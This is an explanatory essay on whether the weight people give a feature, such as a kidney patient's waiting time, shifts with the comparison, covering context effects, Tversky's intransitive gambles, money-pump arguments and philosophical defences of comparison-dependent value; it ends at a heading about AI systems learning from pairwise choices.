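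Rath and Marupudi tested this idea using only numbers in *Re-evaluating the Numerical-Perceptual Distinction in the Attraction Effect* (2025). They had 55 people choose among three fractions and varied how easy the fractions were to compare. When the decoy was much easier to compare with its target than with the rival, the target got 54.5% of the choices that didn't go to the decoy. When both comparisons were about equally easy, it got 50.7%, which was not significantly different from half.

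An experiment in *A Self-directed Expanded Judgment Paradigm* (2026) controlled which options people could compare. Participants looked for the option with the greatest total length of two bars, and could uncover only two options at a time. When the researchers blocked the comparison between the decoy and the rival, the target got 58% of the choices that went to it or the rival. When they blocked the comparison between the decoy and the target, its share fell to 43%. The researchers equalized how long people saw each option, so viewing time can't explain the difference. The analysis included only 18 people, so the experiment needs repeating with more.

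The effects of adding a third option also depend on how the options are laid out. *Attentional Dynamics Explain the Elusive Nature of Context Effects* cites experiments by Cataldo and Cohen. In one, 436 students chose among apartments, with bars showing how good each apartment's size and location were. When the bars were grouped by feature, with all the size bars together and all the location bars together, the students showed the attraction and compromise effects, but the similarity effect was reversed. When the bars were grouped by apartment, the similarity effect appeared, the compromise effect was reversed and the attraction effect vanished.

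The units of measurement may also affect how people compare options. In *Attribute commensurability and context effects in preferential choice*, Hayes, Holmes and Trueblood (2024) tested 954 people with products such as laptops. The attraction and compromise effects were robust when the features had different scales, such as gigahertz for speed and gigabytes for memory, but mostly disappeared when both were ratings on the same scale. They suggest that a common scale leads people to compare one laptop's speed with another's memory, which cancels out the advantage the decoy would otherwise give.

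Surveys about kidneys usually give numbers on different scales, as do the studies in which attraction is most reliable, but the effect may still not appear. When Heydari and colleagues raised all the patients' figures by one unit and replaced the ventilator with the drug remdesivir, adding D moved B's share only from 41% to 42%. The difference from the ventilator result might be chance, but it makes the size of the effect uncertain. Heydari and colleagues also found no compromise effect when they added patient E, which made B the middle option.

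### From three options to two

Attraction can arise even if every comparison between two options stays the same. Rath and colleagues describe a simple model in which an option gets one vote for each option it beats and none for a tie. Suppose patient A ties with both B and D, because each patient in those pairs is better on one feature. B beats D, so B gets one vote and A gets none. B wins the ventilator, although no feature's weight has changed in any comparison. If people could easily see that A was better than D, A would also get a vote and the effect would disappear. Much of the evidence on attraction fits this model, so that evidence can't show that weights shift within a pair.

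The three effects may not have the same cause. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) examines a rule that ranks the options on each feature and adds up the ranks. For example, each patient can score one point for every patient they beat on each feature. With only A and B, both score 1. Adding D gives B a score of 3 and A a score of 2, which favors B. Adding E instead gives all three a score of 2, so being in the middle doesn't help B. The rule can therefore produce attraction but not compromise. This matches what Heydari and colleagues found with the ventilator, but the rule can't explain why attraction was missing with remdesivir, because the ranks were the same. Trueblood and colleagues add that very few people show all three effects in a single experiment.

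In one model, where people usually spend more time comparing similar options, the attraction and compromise effects reverse if people mostly compare dissimilar ones instead. With two options there is only one pair, so people can't shift time from one pair to another. They can still shift time from one feature to another, as the theory of attentional dilution requires, but that is a separate claim that experiments with three options don't test directly.

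One of Simonson and Tversky's results looks more like a weight shift. They offered students a cheap cassette player for $39.99 and a better one for $64.99, and 45% chose the cheap one. When a third player was available for $149.99, 9% chose the cheapest, 48% the middle one and 43% the most expensive. Quality seems to have gained weight relative to price, although the difference between the first two players hadn't changed. Fixed preferences could explain this only if about a third of the students liked the most expensive player best and the middle one least. But Simonson and Tversky tentatively suggest that the lowest quality of three seems less acceptable than the lower quality of two. This explanation can't apply to a pair, where neither option is more extreme than the other.

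The notation in *DeepHalo* (2026), which presents a neural network for predicting choices, makes it easier to see what could carry over. It splits an option's value into separate parts:

value of A = A's own value + effect of B + effect of C + joint effect of B and C

The compromise effect depends on two extreme options together, so it disappears without C. The attraction and similarity effects each come from one other option. An effect of this kind can also occur in a pair, and a weight shift would be an example. In the first section's example, A's lead in Pair 2 was 1.4 with fixed weights and 1.8 with a lower weight for waiting. The extra 0.4 is B's effect on A's value minus A's effect on B's value. A researcher can't detect it from that pair alone, because A might instead have a higher value independent of B.

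Experiments with three options therefore make weight shifts more plausible, because they show that people often don't choose by valuing each option separately and picking the highest. They don't show how large a shift would be, or whether a feature's weight would rise or fall when the options match on the other features. Simonson and Tversky expect people to be more consistent when they evaluate each option separately, and Cataldo and Cohen's results show that layout can change how people compare options. So if P17's weights depend on comparing patients feature by feature, describing each patient in a separate paragraph should weaken the shift, and showing the patients side by side in a table should strengthen it. A researcher could test this by measuring the trade-off rates in both layouts.

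## Can shifting weights make preferences go in circles?

If weights depend on the comparison, a person might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Psychologists call such preferences intransitive. Value-based models cannot produce them, because in these models people prefer the option with the higher value. A circle would require A's value to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible however the values are calculated. Choice noise can occasionally make a person's answers go in a circle, but the options the person chooses more than half the time in each pair still form a consistent order.

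### Five gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) designed five gambles to produce circular preferences. Each offers a chance of a prize and otherwise pays nothing. A gamble's expected value is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
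| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Neighboring gambles differ by only 1/24 in the chance of winning. Someone who ignores this small gap will choose by the prize and prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. But A and E differ by 4/24, which is harder to ignore. If the person now chooses by the chance of winning, they will prefer E to A, making their preferences circular.

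Tversky called this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder. P4 used one for kidneys, considering dependants only if the patients were close on life-years.

The circle comes from ignoring small differences, and it can happen even if the weight of the prize stays the same. Suppose that every 25 cents of prize is worth 1 point and every 1/24 of chance is worth 1.5 points, except that a gap of just 1/24 counts for nothing. Then A beats B by 1 point to 0, and B beats C, C beats D, and D beats E by the same score. But E beats A by 6 points to 4, because the 4/24 gap in their chances counts in full, while the $1 gap in their prizes is still worth 1 point per 25 cents.

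### A circle from a weight shift alone

A weight shift can produce a circle without any small-difference dismissal. In the invented kidney example, a life-year was worth 0.10 and a dependant 0.50. A year of waiting was worth 0.15 between similar patients and 0.05 between patients who were far apart on the other two features. Take these three patients:

| Patient | Life-years gained | Dependants | Years waited |
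|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Y | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Z | 26 | 0 | 4 |

X and Y are similar apart from waiting. X's longer wait is worth 0.6 and Y's extra life-years 0.4, so X leads by 0.2. Y and Z are very different, so Z's longer wait is worth only 0.2. Z's extra life-years add 1.2, for a total of 1.4, but Y's three dependants are worth 1.5, so Y leads by 0.1. Z and X have waited equally long. Z's extra life-years are worth 1.6 and X's dependants 1.5, so Z leads by 0.1. The person therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

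With the weight of waiting fixed at 0.15, Z would beat Y by 0.3, and the order would be Z, X, Y. Diminishing returns on waiting can't explain the circle, because the only two pairs that differ in waiting time both compare four years with none.

A smaller shift in the weight of waiting, to 0.08 instead of 0.05, would not produce a circle here because Z would still narrowly beat Y. A circle would also be impossible if all the weights fell by the same proportion, as in equal attentional dilution, because no preference would reverse.

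Tversky proved a related theorem about models in which a feature's influence depends on the gap between the options on that feature alone, as in focusing. With two features, these models avoid circular preferences only if the same function applies to both gaps, apart from a change of units. With three or more, they do so only if every gap counts in proportion to its size, which means the weights are fixed.

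Judgments of similarity provide a simple example with three features. Suppose three figures get these scores for how closely they resemble a fourth:

| Figure | Angle | Size | Shade |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| H | 1 | 0 | 2 |

F is two points closer than G on angle but one point further away on both size and shade. G has the same kind of advantage over H, and H over F. Someone who is more impressed by one large advantage than by two small ones will choose F over G, G over H and H over F. Someone who is more impressed by the two small advantages will make the opposite choice in each pair.

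In the similarity experiment that Medin, Goldstone and Markman described, 24 of the 58 people clearly had one of these two habits. Habits that could make preferences go in circles thus seem fairly common, at least in judgments of similarity.

### Tversky's participants

Tversky first tested the gambles on 18 Harvard students. Cards showed each prize as a number and the chance of winning as the black part of a disc, so students couldn't calculate the expected values exactly. Each student chose three times between every pair of neighboring gambles and between A and E. Tversky kept the eight students who usually took the larger prize in at least three of the four neighboring pairs but usually chose E over A.

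These eight students returned once a week for five weeks and chose 20 times between the gambles in each of the ten possible pairs. Other gambles were mixed in, which made earlier answers harder to remember. After each session, the students played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

Six of the eight students had preferences that went in circles in the direction Tversky had predicted, and in five cases the result was statistically significant by his test. One student chose A over B 75% of the time, B over C 85%, C over D 80% and D over E 85%, yet chose E over A 85% of the time. Another described choosing by the prize when the chances of winning were close and by the chances when they were far apart. When asked whether this could lead to a circle, the student replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

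Tversky also ran a single session with 36 new students, and 13 of them met the screening criterion. When he doubled the gaps between the chances, only six of the same students met it, as one would expect if people dismiss only small gaps.

A second experiment was closer to the kidney interviews because the options were people. Students compared college applicants on intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Fifteen of 36 students passed the screening, and their choices went in circles in 31% of the sets of three applicants, compared with about 20% expected from noise around a consistent order. However, Tversky had told the students that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, which gave them a good reason to ignore small differences.

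### Circles or changes of mind?

A person can appear to go in circles without having circular preferences. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates this with an academic adviser who always meets a student at the nearest of three places. The adviser teaches in a different building on each of three days, so the ranking of the places by distance is consistent within any one day but changes from day to day. Overall, the adviser picks the alumni center over the library two times out of three, the library over the coffee shop two times out of three, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two times out of three.

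No consistent ranking can include all three steps of a circle. It can include two at most, so for any mixture of consistent rankings

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

The adviser's choices add up to exactly 2. For gambles A, C and E, the choices of the Harvard student with the 85% figures add up to 2.15, which is over the limit. But with only 20 choices per pair, chance could easily produce an excess of this size. Regenwetter and colleagues found that only one of Tversky's eight students exceeded the limits significantly.

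They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, raising the prizes to allow for inflation. One student exceeded the limits significantly, which they considered no more than expected by chance. But the same student also exceeded them with a second set of cash gambles, so this may well have been a real circle.

The test can also miss real circles. Someone who takes each of the three steps in a circle 60% of the time gets a total of only 1.8. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) contrasts the method with another approach and notes that the method assumes people draw a preference at random for every choice.

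### Counting repeated circles

Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, had used a different method. They gave Tversky's gambles to about 1,400 people, who answered every question twice. The researchers used how often people changed their answers to estimate how often they made mistakes, and then estimated how many people's preferences would go in circles without those mistakes. The estimates were 1% to 5% when people saw the chances of winning as numbers, and 6% when they saw only pie charts. Birnbaum and Gutierrez suggest that some people couldn't see the difference between slices of similar size.

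These estimates cover only gambles A, C and E, so they miss some circles. Someone who ignores a gap of 1/24 but not one of 2/24 prefers E to C, C to A and E to A. Those three preferences are consistent, but the same person goes in a circle over all five gambles. By Tversky's looser screening criterion, 8% to 9% of people qualified when they saw only numbers and 22% when they saw only pie charts. The 22% is closer to Tversky's 13 out of 36.

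Birnbaum and Gutierrez also tested whether people consider features one at a time. People chose between a risky gamble that paid $7.25 or $1.25 and a safe one that paid $4.25 or $3.25. Both gambles had a 5% chance of the larger prize in one question and a 95% chance in the other. Someone who considers one feature at a time would ignore the chance, because it is the same for both gambles, and would make the same choice in both questions. But 59% of people chose the safe gamble at 5% and the risky one at 95%, and did so again when the questions were repeated. So did 26 of the 37 people who met Tversky's criterion for circles in that experiment, which suggests that most of them also combined the chance with the prize. In Birnbaum's 2010 tests, too, few people's choices fitted any rule that considers features one at a time.

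### Newer evidence for circles

*Risky decision making*, a 2016 paper, lists three failed attempts to reproduce Tversky's pattern. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) found more circles when they reanalyzed Tversky's experiment and four repetitions of it. They compared how well models that allow circles and models that don't explained each person's choices. In one model, the lead of the gamble with the larger prize changes by the same amount with each additional step between the gambles. For the Harvard student with the 85% figures, the lead falls from 1.5 between neighbors to 0.6 at two steps, −0.4 at three and −1.4 at four. The student therefore switches from choosing by the prize to choosing by the chance of winning somewhere between two and three steps.

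A model with circular preferences had the most support for 41 people. Ten of them came from the two experiments that had screened their participants, and the other 31 were among the 77 unscreened people (40%). The best of a handful of models may still be wrong, so this evidence is weaker than it seems. The gradual model usually did better than one with a sharp threshold, so most of these 41 people seem to have weighed both features instead of ignoring one.

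Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, looked for circles that could not be explained by any consistent preferences plus noise. People take longer to choose when they are nearly indifferent, which is also when noise is most likely to change their answer. If noise caused the circles, most should therefore include at least one slow choice. But in two earlier experiments, 54% and 90% of the circles contained only fast choices. This is good evidence that some circles are real, although these are percentages of circles, not people. One of the two experiments was also among the five that Ranyard and colleagues analyzed, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

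The share of people who count as intransitive depends heavily on the test:

| Analysis | People | Test | Share intransitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky | 8, screened from 18 | Majority choices form a circle | 5 of 8 |
| Ranyard and colleagues | The same 8 | The same, with corrected statistics | 3 of 8 |
| Regenwetter and colleagues | The same 8 | No mixture of consistent rankings fits | 1 of 8 |
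| Regenwetter and colleagues | 18, unscreened | No mixture of consistent rankings fits | 1 of 18 |
| Birnbaum and Gutierrez, with numbers | 1,044 | Circles among A, C and E, allowing for mistakes | 1–5% |
| Birnbaum and Gutierrez, pie charts only | 361 | Circles among A, C and E, allowing for mistakes | 6% |
| Ranyard and colleagues | 77, unscreened | A model with circles has the most support | 31 of 77 |

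Gambles designed to produce circles thus seem to do so in a minority of people, somewhere between a few percent and 40 percent. Circles are probably much rarer among ordinary options. Tversky mentions seven earlier experiments on preferences that found no significant circles, and suggests that this was partly because nobody had chosen the options to produce a particular circle.

### Weight shifts without circles

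Weight shifts could be much more common than circular preferences. In the example with patients X, Y and Z, a circle arises only if Y's combined advantage over each of the other two on life-years and dependants is between 0.2 and 0.6, and is larger over X than over Z. Most sets of three patients would fall outside this narrow range, so the same shift in the weight of waiting would leave their order consistent.

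Noise would hide many of the remaining circles. Leads of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 mean the person takes the three steps of the circle about 55%, 52% and 52% of the time. Showing that either 52% figure is above 50% would take about 3,000 answers to the same question. As proportions, the three figures add up to about 1.6, so the test used by Regenwetter and colleagues would not detect this circle however many answers they collected. For the sum to exceed the test's limit of 2, the leads would have to be about 0.7 each, over five times their present average.

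Strong circles are rare, which suggests that large, uneven changes in weight are uncommon with Tversky's gambles. But we can infer little from this about moderate changes, or about choices with more features. More circles among these gambles also would not prove that one feature's gap affects another feature's weight, because the gaps in chance and prize always widen together. If chance gained weight as its gap widened, the cause could be that gap or the wider gap in prizes.

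The compensation experiments can provide evidence of a weight shift even when preferences don't go in circles. Someone can have a consistent order, such as chocolates now, chocolates later, pen now, and pen later, from most to least preferred, and still ask for payments that suggest a weight shift.

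## Is it a mistake for a weight to depend on the comparison?

Someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X seems to have made a mistake. A shifting weight is less obviously a mistake in itself, since most shifts would leave a person's order of preference consistent.

Even if shifting weights never led to circles, they could be criticized for changing how much a claim counts when its basis stays the same. In both Pair 1 and Pair 2 of the invented example, B has waited four years longer than A. If this gives B a claim to the kidney, that claim rests on their waiting times, which are the same in both pairs. A's extra life-years in Pair 2 give A a claim too, but they don't shorten B's wait. Yet with the lower weight, B's four extra years of waiting make up for only two life-years instead of six, and B could fairly ask why.

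Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Persson*, calls the view behind this objection the Internal Aspects View. On this view, how good an outcome is depends only on the features of that outcome and can be represented by a number or range of numbers. Value-based models assume the same about options. But people who think weights should shift reject this assumption, so the objection alone won't persuade them. The money-pump argument is meant to show that rejecting it can lose people money.

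### Paying to go in a circle

A money pump is a series of trades that each look like an improvement but together leave a person worse off. *Money-Pump Arguments* illustrates it with a dean who offers a candidate three contracts. The candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, but prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. Starting with the full professorship, the candidate pays the dean $20 for each swap to a preferred contract. After three swaps, the candidate has the original contract back and is $60 poorer.

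Circular preferences can also make people lose something other than money. Suppose a hospital has allocated a kidney to X, and someone with the circular preferences from the previous section can change the decision. They switch to Z, whom they prefer to X, and then to Y, whom they prefer to Z. The delay has made X's condition worse, so X would now gain nine life-years instead of ten. X still leads Y by 0.1, so they switch back. X gets the kidney, as the hospital had first decided, but gains one year less.

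This works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. A person who knows the whole sequence can reason backwards from the last step, where they would switch from Y to the weakened X. Switching from Z to Y would therefore leave them with the weakened X, and they prefer Z to that. So they stop after the first switch, Z gets the kidney, and no patient loses any life-years through delay.

To get around foresight, the Upfront Money Pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* offers the bad deal first. In the kidney example, a committee might consider three proposals in a fixed order:

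1. Operate on X today, in worse conditions, so that X gains nine life-years.
2. Give the kidney to Y.
3. Give the kidney to Z.

Accepting a proposal ends the meeting. If the committee rejects all three, X has a normal operation and gains ten life-years. Someone with the circular preferences knows they would accept the third proposal, because they prefer Z to X. Rejecting the second would mean choosing Z, and they prefer Y to Z, so they would accept the second. Rejecting the first would mean choosing Y, and they prefer X to Y even if X gains only nine life-years, so they accept the first, although X would have gained ten if they had rejected all three.

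Earlier money pumps that worked against people with foresight relied on the doubtful assumption that people would keep choosing rationally, and trust themselves to do so, even after making an irrational choice. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* avoids this problem by using a sequence in which every recommended choice ends the process, as it does in the committee's agenda.

Someone could still avoid being exploited by resolving at the start to reject all three proposals and then doing so. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) accepts that a resolute person can't be exploited, but argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness. It also questions whether being exploitable proves irrationality. The resolute committee member would have to give X the kidney at the last step while still preferring Z, which is a strange defense of that preference.

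The classic argument also covers only circles in which every preference is strict, as Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*. Someone who prefers X to Y, but is indifferent between Y and Z and between Z and X, also violates transitivity. But they have no reason to pay for two of the three swaps, so the pump fails. Mongin discusses an attempt by Gustafsson to cover such cases by replacing the options with lotteries. *On Money Pumps* (2001) proves that people can break all the standard rules of consistency and still be safe from pumps, without passing up opportunities to gain.

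Most weight shifts don't produce circles among the options on offer, so they might seem safe as well. But a circle can appear once money changes hands. Take someone who asks for the average payments in the 2014 experiment by Cubitt and colleagues, and who would pay as much to bring a good forward as they would ask to put it off. They start with the chocolates now and make four trades:

| Gives up | Gets | Payment |
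|---|---|---|
| Chocolates now | Pen later | Receives $0.12 |
| Pen later | Pen now | Pays $3.91 |
| Pen now | Chocolates later | Receives $0.86 |
| Chocolates later | Chocolates now | Pays $5.31 |

They have the chocolates again and are $8.24 poorer. Each trade leaves them indifferent, so a trader would have to add a cent or two to tempt them. If they had fixed values and a dollar was always worth the same to them, the payments would cancel out. The averages came from separate groups, so the experiment didn't show that any one person would make all four trades. The same reasoning applies to kidneys, with life-years in place of dollars. If four years of waiting are worth six life-years in one comparison and two in another, some series of exchanges will leave a person with the same patient they started with, but fewer life-years.

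Hospitals don't run such agendas, and a person might never meet a trader who exploited them. The money pump still shows that these preferences can't all be a good guide to what to do, but it doesn't show which of them to give up.

### Two drownings

Moral philosophers often compare two cases that differ in only one factor and conclude how much that factor matters in general. Rachels (1975) used this method in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* to argue that killing is no worse in itself than letting someone die. Smith, who will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, drowns the boy in the bath. Jones has the same motive and plan, but as he enters the bathroom the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push his head back under if necessary.

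Rachels thinks Jones behaved no better than Smith, so the difference between killing and letting die does not matter morally in itself. He applies this to medicine, arguing that a doctor who withholds treatment for humane reasons, after which the patient dies, is in the same moral position as one who gives a lethal injection for humane reasons.

Kagan (1988), in *The Additive Fallacy*, objected to generalizing from one pair of cases to all others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that this step assumes a factor that matters anywhere will make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. Kagan traces this to a further assumption, that an act's moral status is the sum of the separate effects of its features. But the effects might combine in some other way. For example, letting someone die might be less bad than killing them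 only if one didn't want the person dead. Jones did want the person dead, so his case wouldn't reveal the difference.

Kagan also points out that some matched pairs give the opposite result. Killing one person to save five others seems far worse than letting one person die while saving five. If each pair revealed a general truth, killing would be both worse than letting die and no worse than it.

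This is a good reason not to assume that waiting time has the same weight in Pair 2 as in Pair 1. It doesn't follow that the weight may depend on the other patient, though, because Kagan's argument concerns how the features of one act combine. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, discusses a similar example inspired by Kant, in which happiness is good for a virtuous person to have but bad for a vicious one. With invented values, it might look like this:

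| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 10 | 4 |
| Vicious | −5 | −2 |

Happiness adds 6 in the first row and subtracts 3 in the second, so it has no single weight. But each of the four combinations has the same value in every comparison, so preferences among them can't be circular. The interviewees who counted dependent children only if the children were young held this kind of view.

Brown argues that even additivity, properly defined, allows for Kant's view. The simple rule that two facts together are worth the sum of their separate values leads to absurdity. If one combines a fact with itself, its value must equal twice its value, so every fact is worth nothing. Brown's corrected rule avoids counting any overlap twice:

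value of (X and Y) = value of X + value of (not-X or Y)

This rule places almost no limits on the values of complete cases, so it permits all four numbers in the table. A weight shift is more radical than anything in Kagan's or Brown's examples, because it means a complete case does not have the same value in every comparison.

P17's idea would even help Rachels. If a factor counts most when cases are otherwise alike, and killing counts for nothing even then, it's hard to see why it would count for more elsewhere. The idea would be a bigger problem for philosophers who use matched cases to show that a factor is important, because they would overestimate how much it matters in less similar cases.

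### Reasons that depend on the alternative

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends a more general view, called holism about reasons, in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). On this view, a fact that is a reason in one case need not be a reason in another. A long wait might be a reason to choose a patient in most cases, but not if the patient had turned down several suitable kidneys. Dancy also allows for facts that strengthen or weaken a reason without being reasons themselves. Similarity between two patients could be such a fact, so holism is compatible with a weight that shifts with similarity.

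Holism alone wouldn't rule out the claim that waiting time counts for more on Tuesdays, though, so a defender of P17 would still have to explain why similarity strengthens the claim of a patient who has waited longer. The example of the refused kidneys doesn't help with this, because it concerns one patient's history. A critic could also reply that the real reason is unfair delay, which keeps its full weight but is missing when a patient has chosen to wait.

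Temkin comes closer to defending the shift itself. On what he calls the Essentially Comparative View, which factors matter in judging an outcome, and how much, can depend on the alternative. In *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, Dancy discusses an example from Derek Parfit. One world contains only well-off people, and a second contains the same people plus others who are worse off but have lives worth living. The second world is unequal, but Parfit denies that this makes it worse than the first, because the inequality comes only from adding people. The inequality does seem to count against the second world when it is compared with a third, in which everyone from the second world is equally well off.

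Another of Temkin's examples resembles P17's remark more closely. The review of *Rethinking the Good* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes two groups of cancer patients who go into remission. The smaller group had a slightly more serious cancer, so each of its members benefits a little more. Temkin holds that helping the larger group is better if the difference in benefit is small enough and the larger group is large enough. So when the benefits are close, the number of people decides which group it is better to help.

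In the article *Rethinking the Good – A Small Taste* (2014), Temkin uses similar comparisons in a spectrum argument. In a simple version, two years of severe pain seem worse than one year of slightly more severe pain, and four years of slightly milder pain seem worse still. After enough steps the pain is only a faint ache, which seems much better than the original year of agony, however long it lasts. Duration matters most when the pains are about equally severe, but counts for little when one is far more severe. If all these judgments are right, "worse than" is not transitive.

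This is a real defense of a weight shift, because the gap in intensity changes the weight of duration. But the judgment that completes the cycle isn't very secure. After 99 doublings the ache would last more than 600 billion billion billion years, and nobody can imagine that well enough to compare it with a year of agony. One could also doubt a step in between.

Even if Temkin is right about pain, his argument supports P17 only in some comparisons. In Pair 2, A stands to gain far more than B, and it seems reasonable that waiting one's turn should matter less when so much is at stake for someone else. In Pair 3, B's three extra dependants balance A's 15 life-years, so neither patient has the stronger claim apart from waiting time. That makes Pair 3 a better test of whether weights shift, but it's much less clear why waiting should matter less there just because the patients are different.

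Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases. His argument relies on utilities that depend on the differences between options but aren't proportional to them. This would justify something like focusing, where a large gap in life-years counts more than proportionally, but it doesn't obviously justify changing the weight of waiting when the gap in waiting stays the same.

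Other philosophers accept that value can depend on the alternatives but deny that this leads to circular preferences. In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield gives the example of a fine meal whose value might depend on what other meals were possible. Choosing the meal over soup and choosing it over a feast could then count as different outcomes. If X chosen over Y and X chosen over Z were also treated as different outcomes, preferences among X, Y and Z would never form a circle.

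*Money-Pump Arguments* points out that if people may divide outcomes as finely as they like, any series of choices becomes rational. The book proposes treating two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Diners may reasonably care that they turned down a feast, but it's harder to see why anyone should care whether X got the kidney instead of Y or instead of Z, once they have accounted for everything about Y and Z.

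### Features that only break ties

Some of the kidney interviewees wanted certain features to count only as tie-breakers. One can defend this without saying that a weight shifts. Someone might think it wrong to deny a patient years of life because another has more children, but still prefer using the number of children to tossing a coin when the patients are otherwise equal. If "equal" means exactly equal, this rule always gives a consistent order, as in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match. A very small fixed weight would have nearly the same effect.

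The trouble starts when a tie includes options that are merely close, because ignoring small gaps can produce circles, as it can with Tversky's gambles. Suppose someone gives priority to life-years but treats a gap of up to five years as a tie, which waiting time then breaks:

| Patient | Life-years gained | Years waited |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 4 |
| Q | 14 | 2 |
| R | 18 | 0 |

P beats Q and Q beats R because the patients in each pair are close on life-years and the winner has waited longer. But R beats P because R would gain eight more life-years. In *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice*, Manzini and Mariotti (2005) show that methods that apply criteria one after another can produce such cycles in pairwise choices. When all three patients are on the list, such a method can still give a clear answer, because R's advantage in life-years rules out P and Q then beats R on waiting time.

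If doctors can't predict life expectancy more precisely than the five-year margin, that is a reason to give a small predicted gap less weight, but not to ignore it, unless the prediction tells us nothing about which patient would live longer. A simple rule may be easier to apply and explain, which is a practical reason to accept a few circles, but that doesn't show that waiting time matters more between similar patients.

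### Learning from the options

People may also change their answers because the options give them information. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, describe experiments that Müller-Trede, Sher and McKenzie published in 2015. Participants chose between sound systems with three made-up features:

| System | Harmonic range (mill) | Sound depth (sones) | Acoustic power (phons) |
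|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 17 | 3.4 |
| B | 26 | 12 | 2.0 |
| C | 16 | 29 | 1.4 |

Nobody knows whether 2.0 phons is a lot, so people have to judge from the systems they see. Someone who sees only A and B may conclude that A is good on two features and B on one, and choose A if the features seem equally important. By the same reasoning, they will choose B over C and C over A. Each choice is sensible given the information in that pair, but together the choices form a cycle.

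A third of the participants had circles strong enough to significantly exceed the limits that Regenwetter and colleagues used. In a second task, where some values were missing, more than half did. Both shares are far higher than the share Regenwetter and colleagues found with Tversky's gambles.

The defense depends on people forgetting the earlier pairs. Someone who remembered all three systems would see that each is best on one feature, second on another and worst on the third, and would have no reason to make circular choices.

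McKenzie and colleagues propose that such an effect is reasonable if the options change people's choices only as much as they change people's beliefs, and if those beliefs affect choices in a sensible way. Sher and McKenzie ran this kind of test in 2014 with two job applicants. One had a grade average of 3.8 and had written 10 programs in an invented programming language, and the other had a 3.1 average and had written 70. When people saw only one applicant, they offered the first a higher salary, but when they saw both, they offered the second more. Sher and McKenzie also asked people how many programs they thought applicants usually wrote, and gave these estimates to new participants who each judged only one applicant. The same reversal appeared, so different beliefs about what was normal could explain it without any change in weights.

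*Intransitive Choices* (1996) proves that if the available options affect a person's beliefs about quality even slightly, circular choices must appear somewhere under any practicable description of the decision. One could therefore use this defense to excuse almost any circular choices by supposing that the person had learned something. That makes it important to measure people's beliefs separately, as Sher and McKenzie did.

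A reasonable inference can also lead to the worse choice. In a model by Shubatt and Yang, a person can't easily compare X with Y, and X is better. The person also sees a third option, Z, which is unavailable and clearly worse than Y. This is evidence that Y is good, and the person has no similar evidence about X, so they choose Y.

This defense is harder to apply to P17 because the gap in waiting time can be the same in both comparisons. The pairs may then contain the same information about waiting, even though the gap in life-years has changed. That change would have to provide information about how much a long wait matters, and it's hard to see how it could in a survey with invented patients. The defense works better for a feature whose usual range people don't know. Telling people the range before they start could remove most of this effect.

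### A considered weight or a lapse?

Choices alone are unlikely to settle whether someone endorses a weight shift. *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (2023) proves that some models with circular preferences predict exactly the same choice frequencies as some models without them. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as how people respond when they see their own answers side by side.

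A researcher could ask someone how many extra life-years would make up for four years of waiting, first when the patients are otherwise identical and then when they differ as much as those in Pair 3. If the answers differ, say six and two, the person could look at both together and decide whether to keep them. If they say they hadn't noticed the difference and change one answer, it was probably a lapse. If they keep both answers, give a reason for the difference, and apply that reason to new patients a week later, they have a considered view.

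*Rational choice* suggests a related test. A series of decisions should lead only to an outcome the person might have chosen directly from all the possible outcomes. The committee member in the money pump fails this test, because nobody who could choose freely would give X nine life-years instead of ten. The paper concludes that people who are irrational in this sense could be talked out of their preferences.

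Talking it through would narrow the choice among patients X, Y and Z. Z comes first if the person settles on a weight of 0.15 for each year of waiting, and Y comes first if they settle on 0.05. X never comes first, because Z has waited just as long and scores higher on the other two features combined.

People might change their answers only to please the interviewer or to seem consistent, so a fair test would give them an argument for each side. In experiments by Yamamoto and colleagues, the gap in payments shrank but didn't disappear when the same people saw all four pairs of goods. This result only hints at what such a test might find. The participants saw the choices one after another and nobody asked them to reconcile their answers, so they may not have noticed any conflict.

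A person's reason matters as well as their persistence. P17's remark isn't enough to defend a shift, because it also fits fixed weights. P17 would have to explain why the same four years should make up for six years of life in one comparison and only two in another.

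## What happens when an AI system learns weights from pairwise choices?

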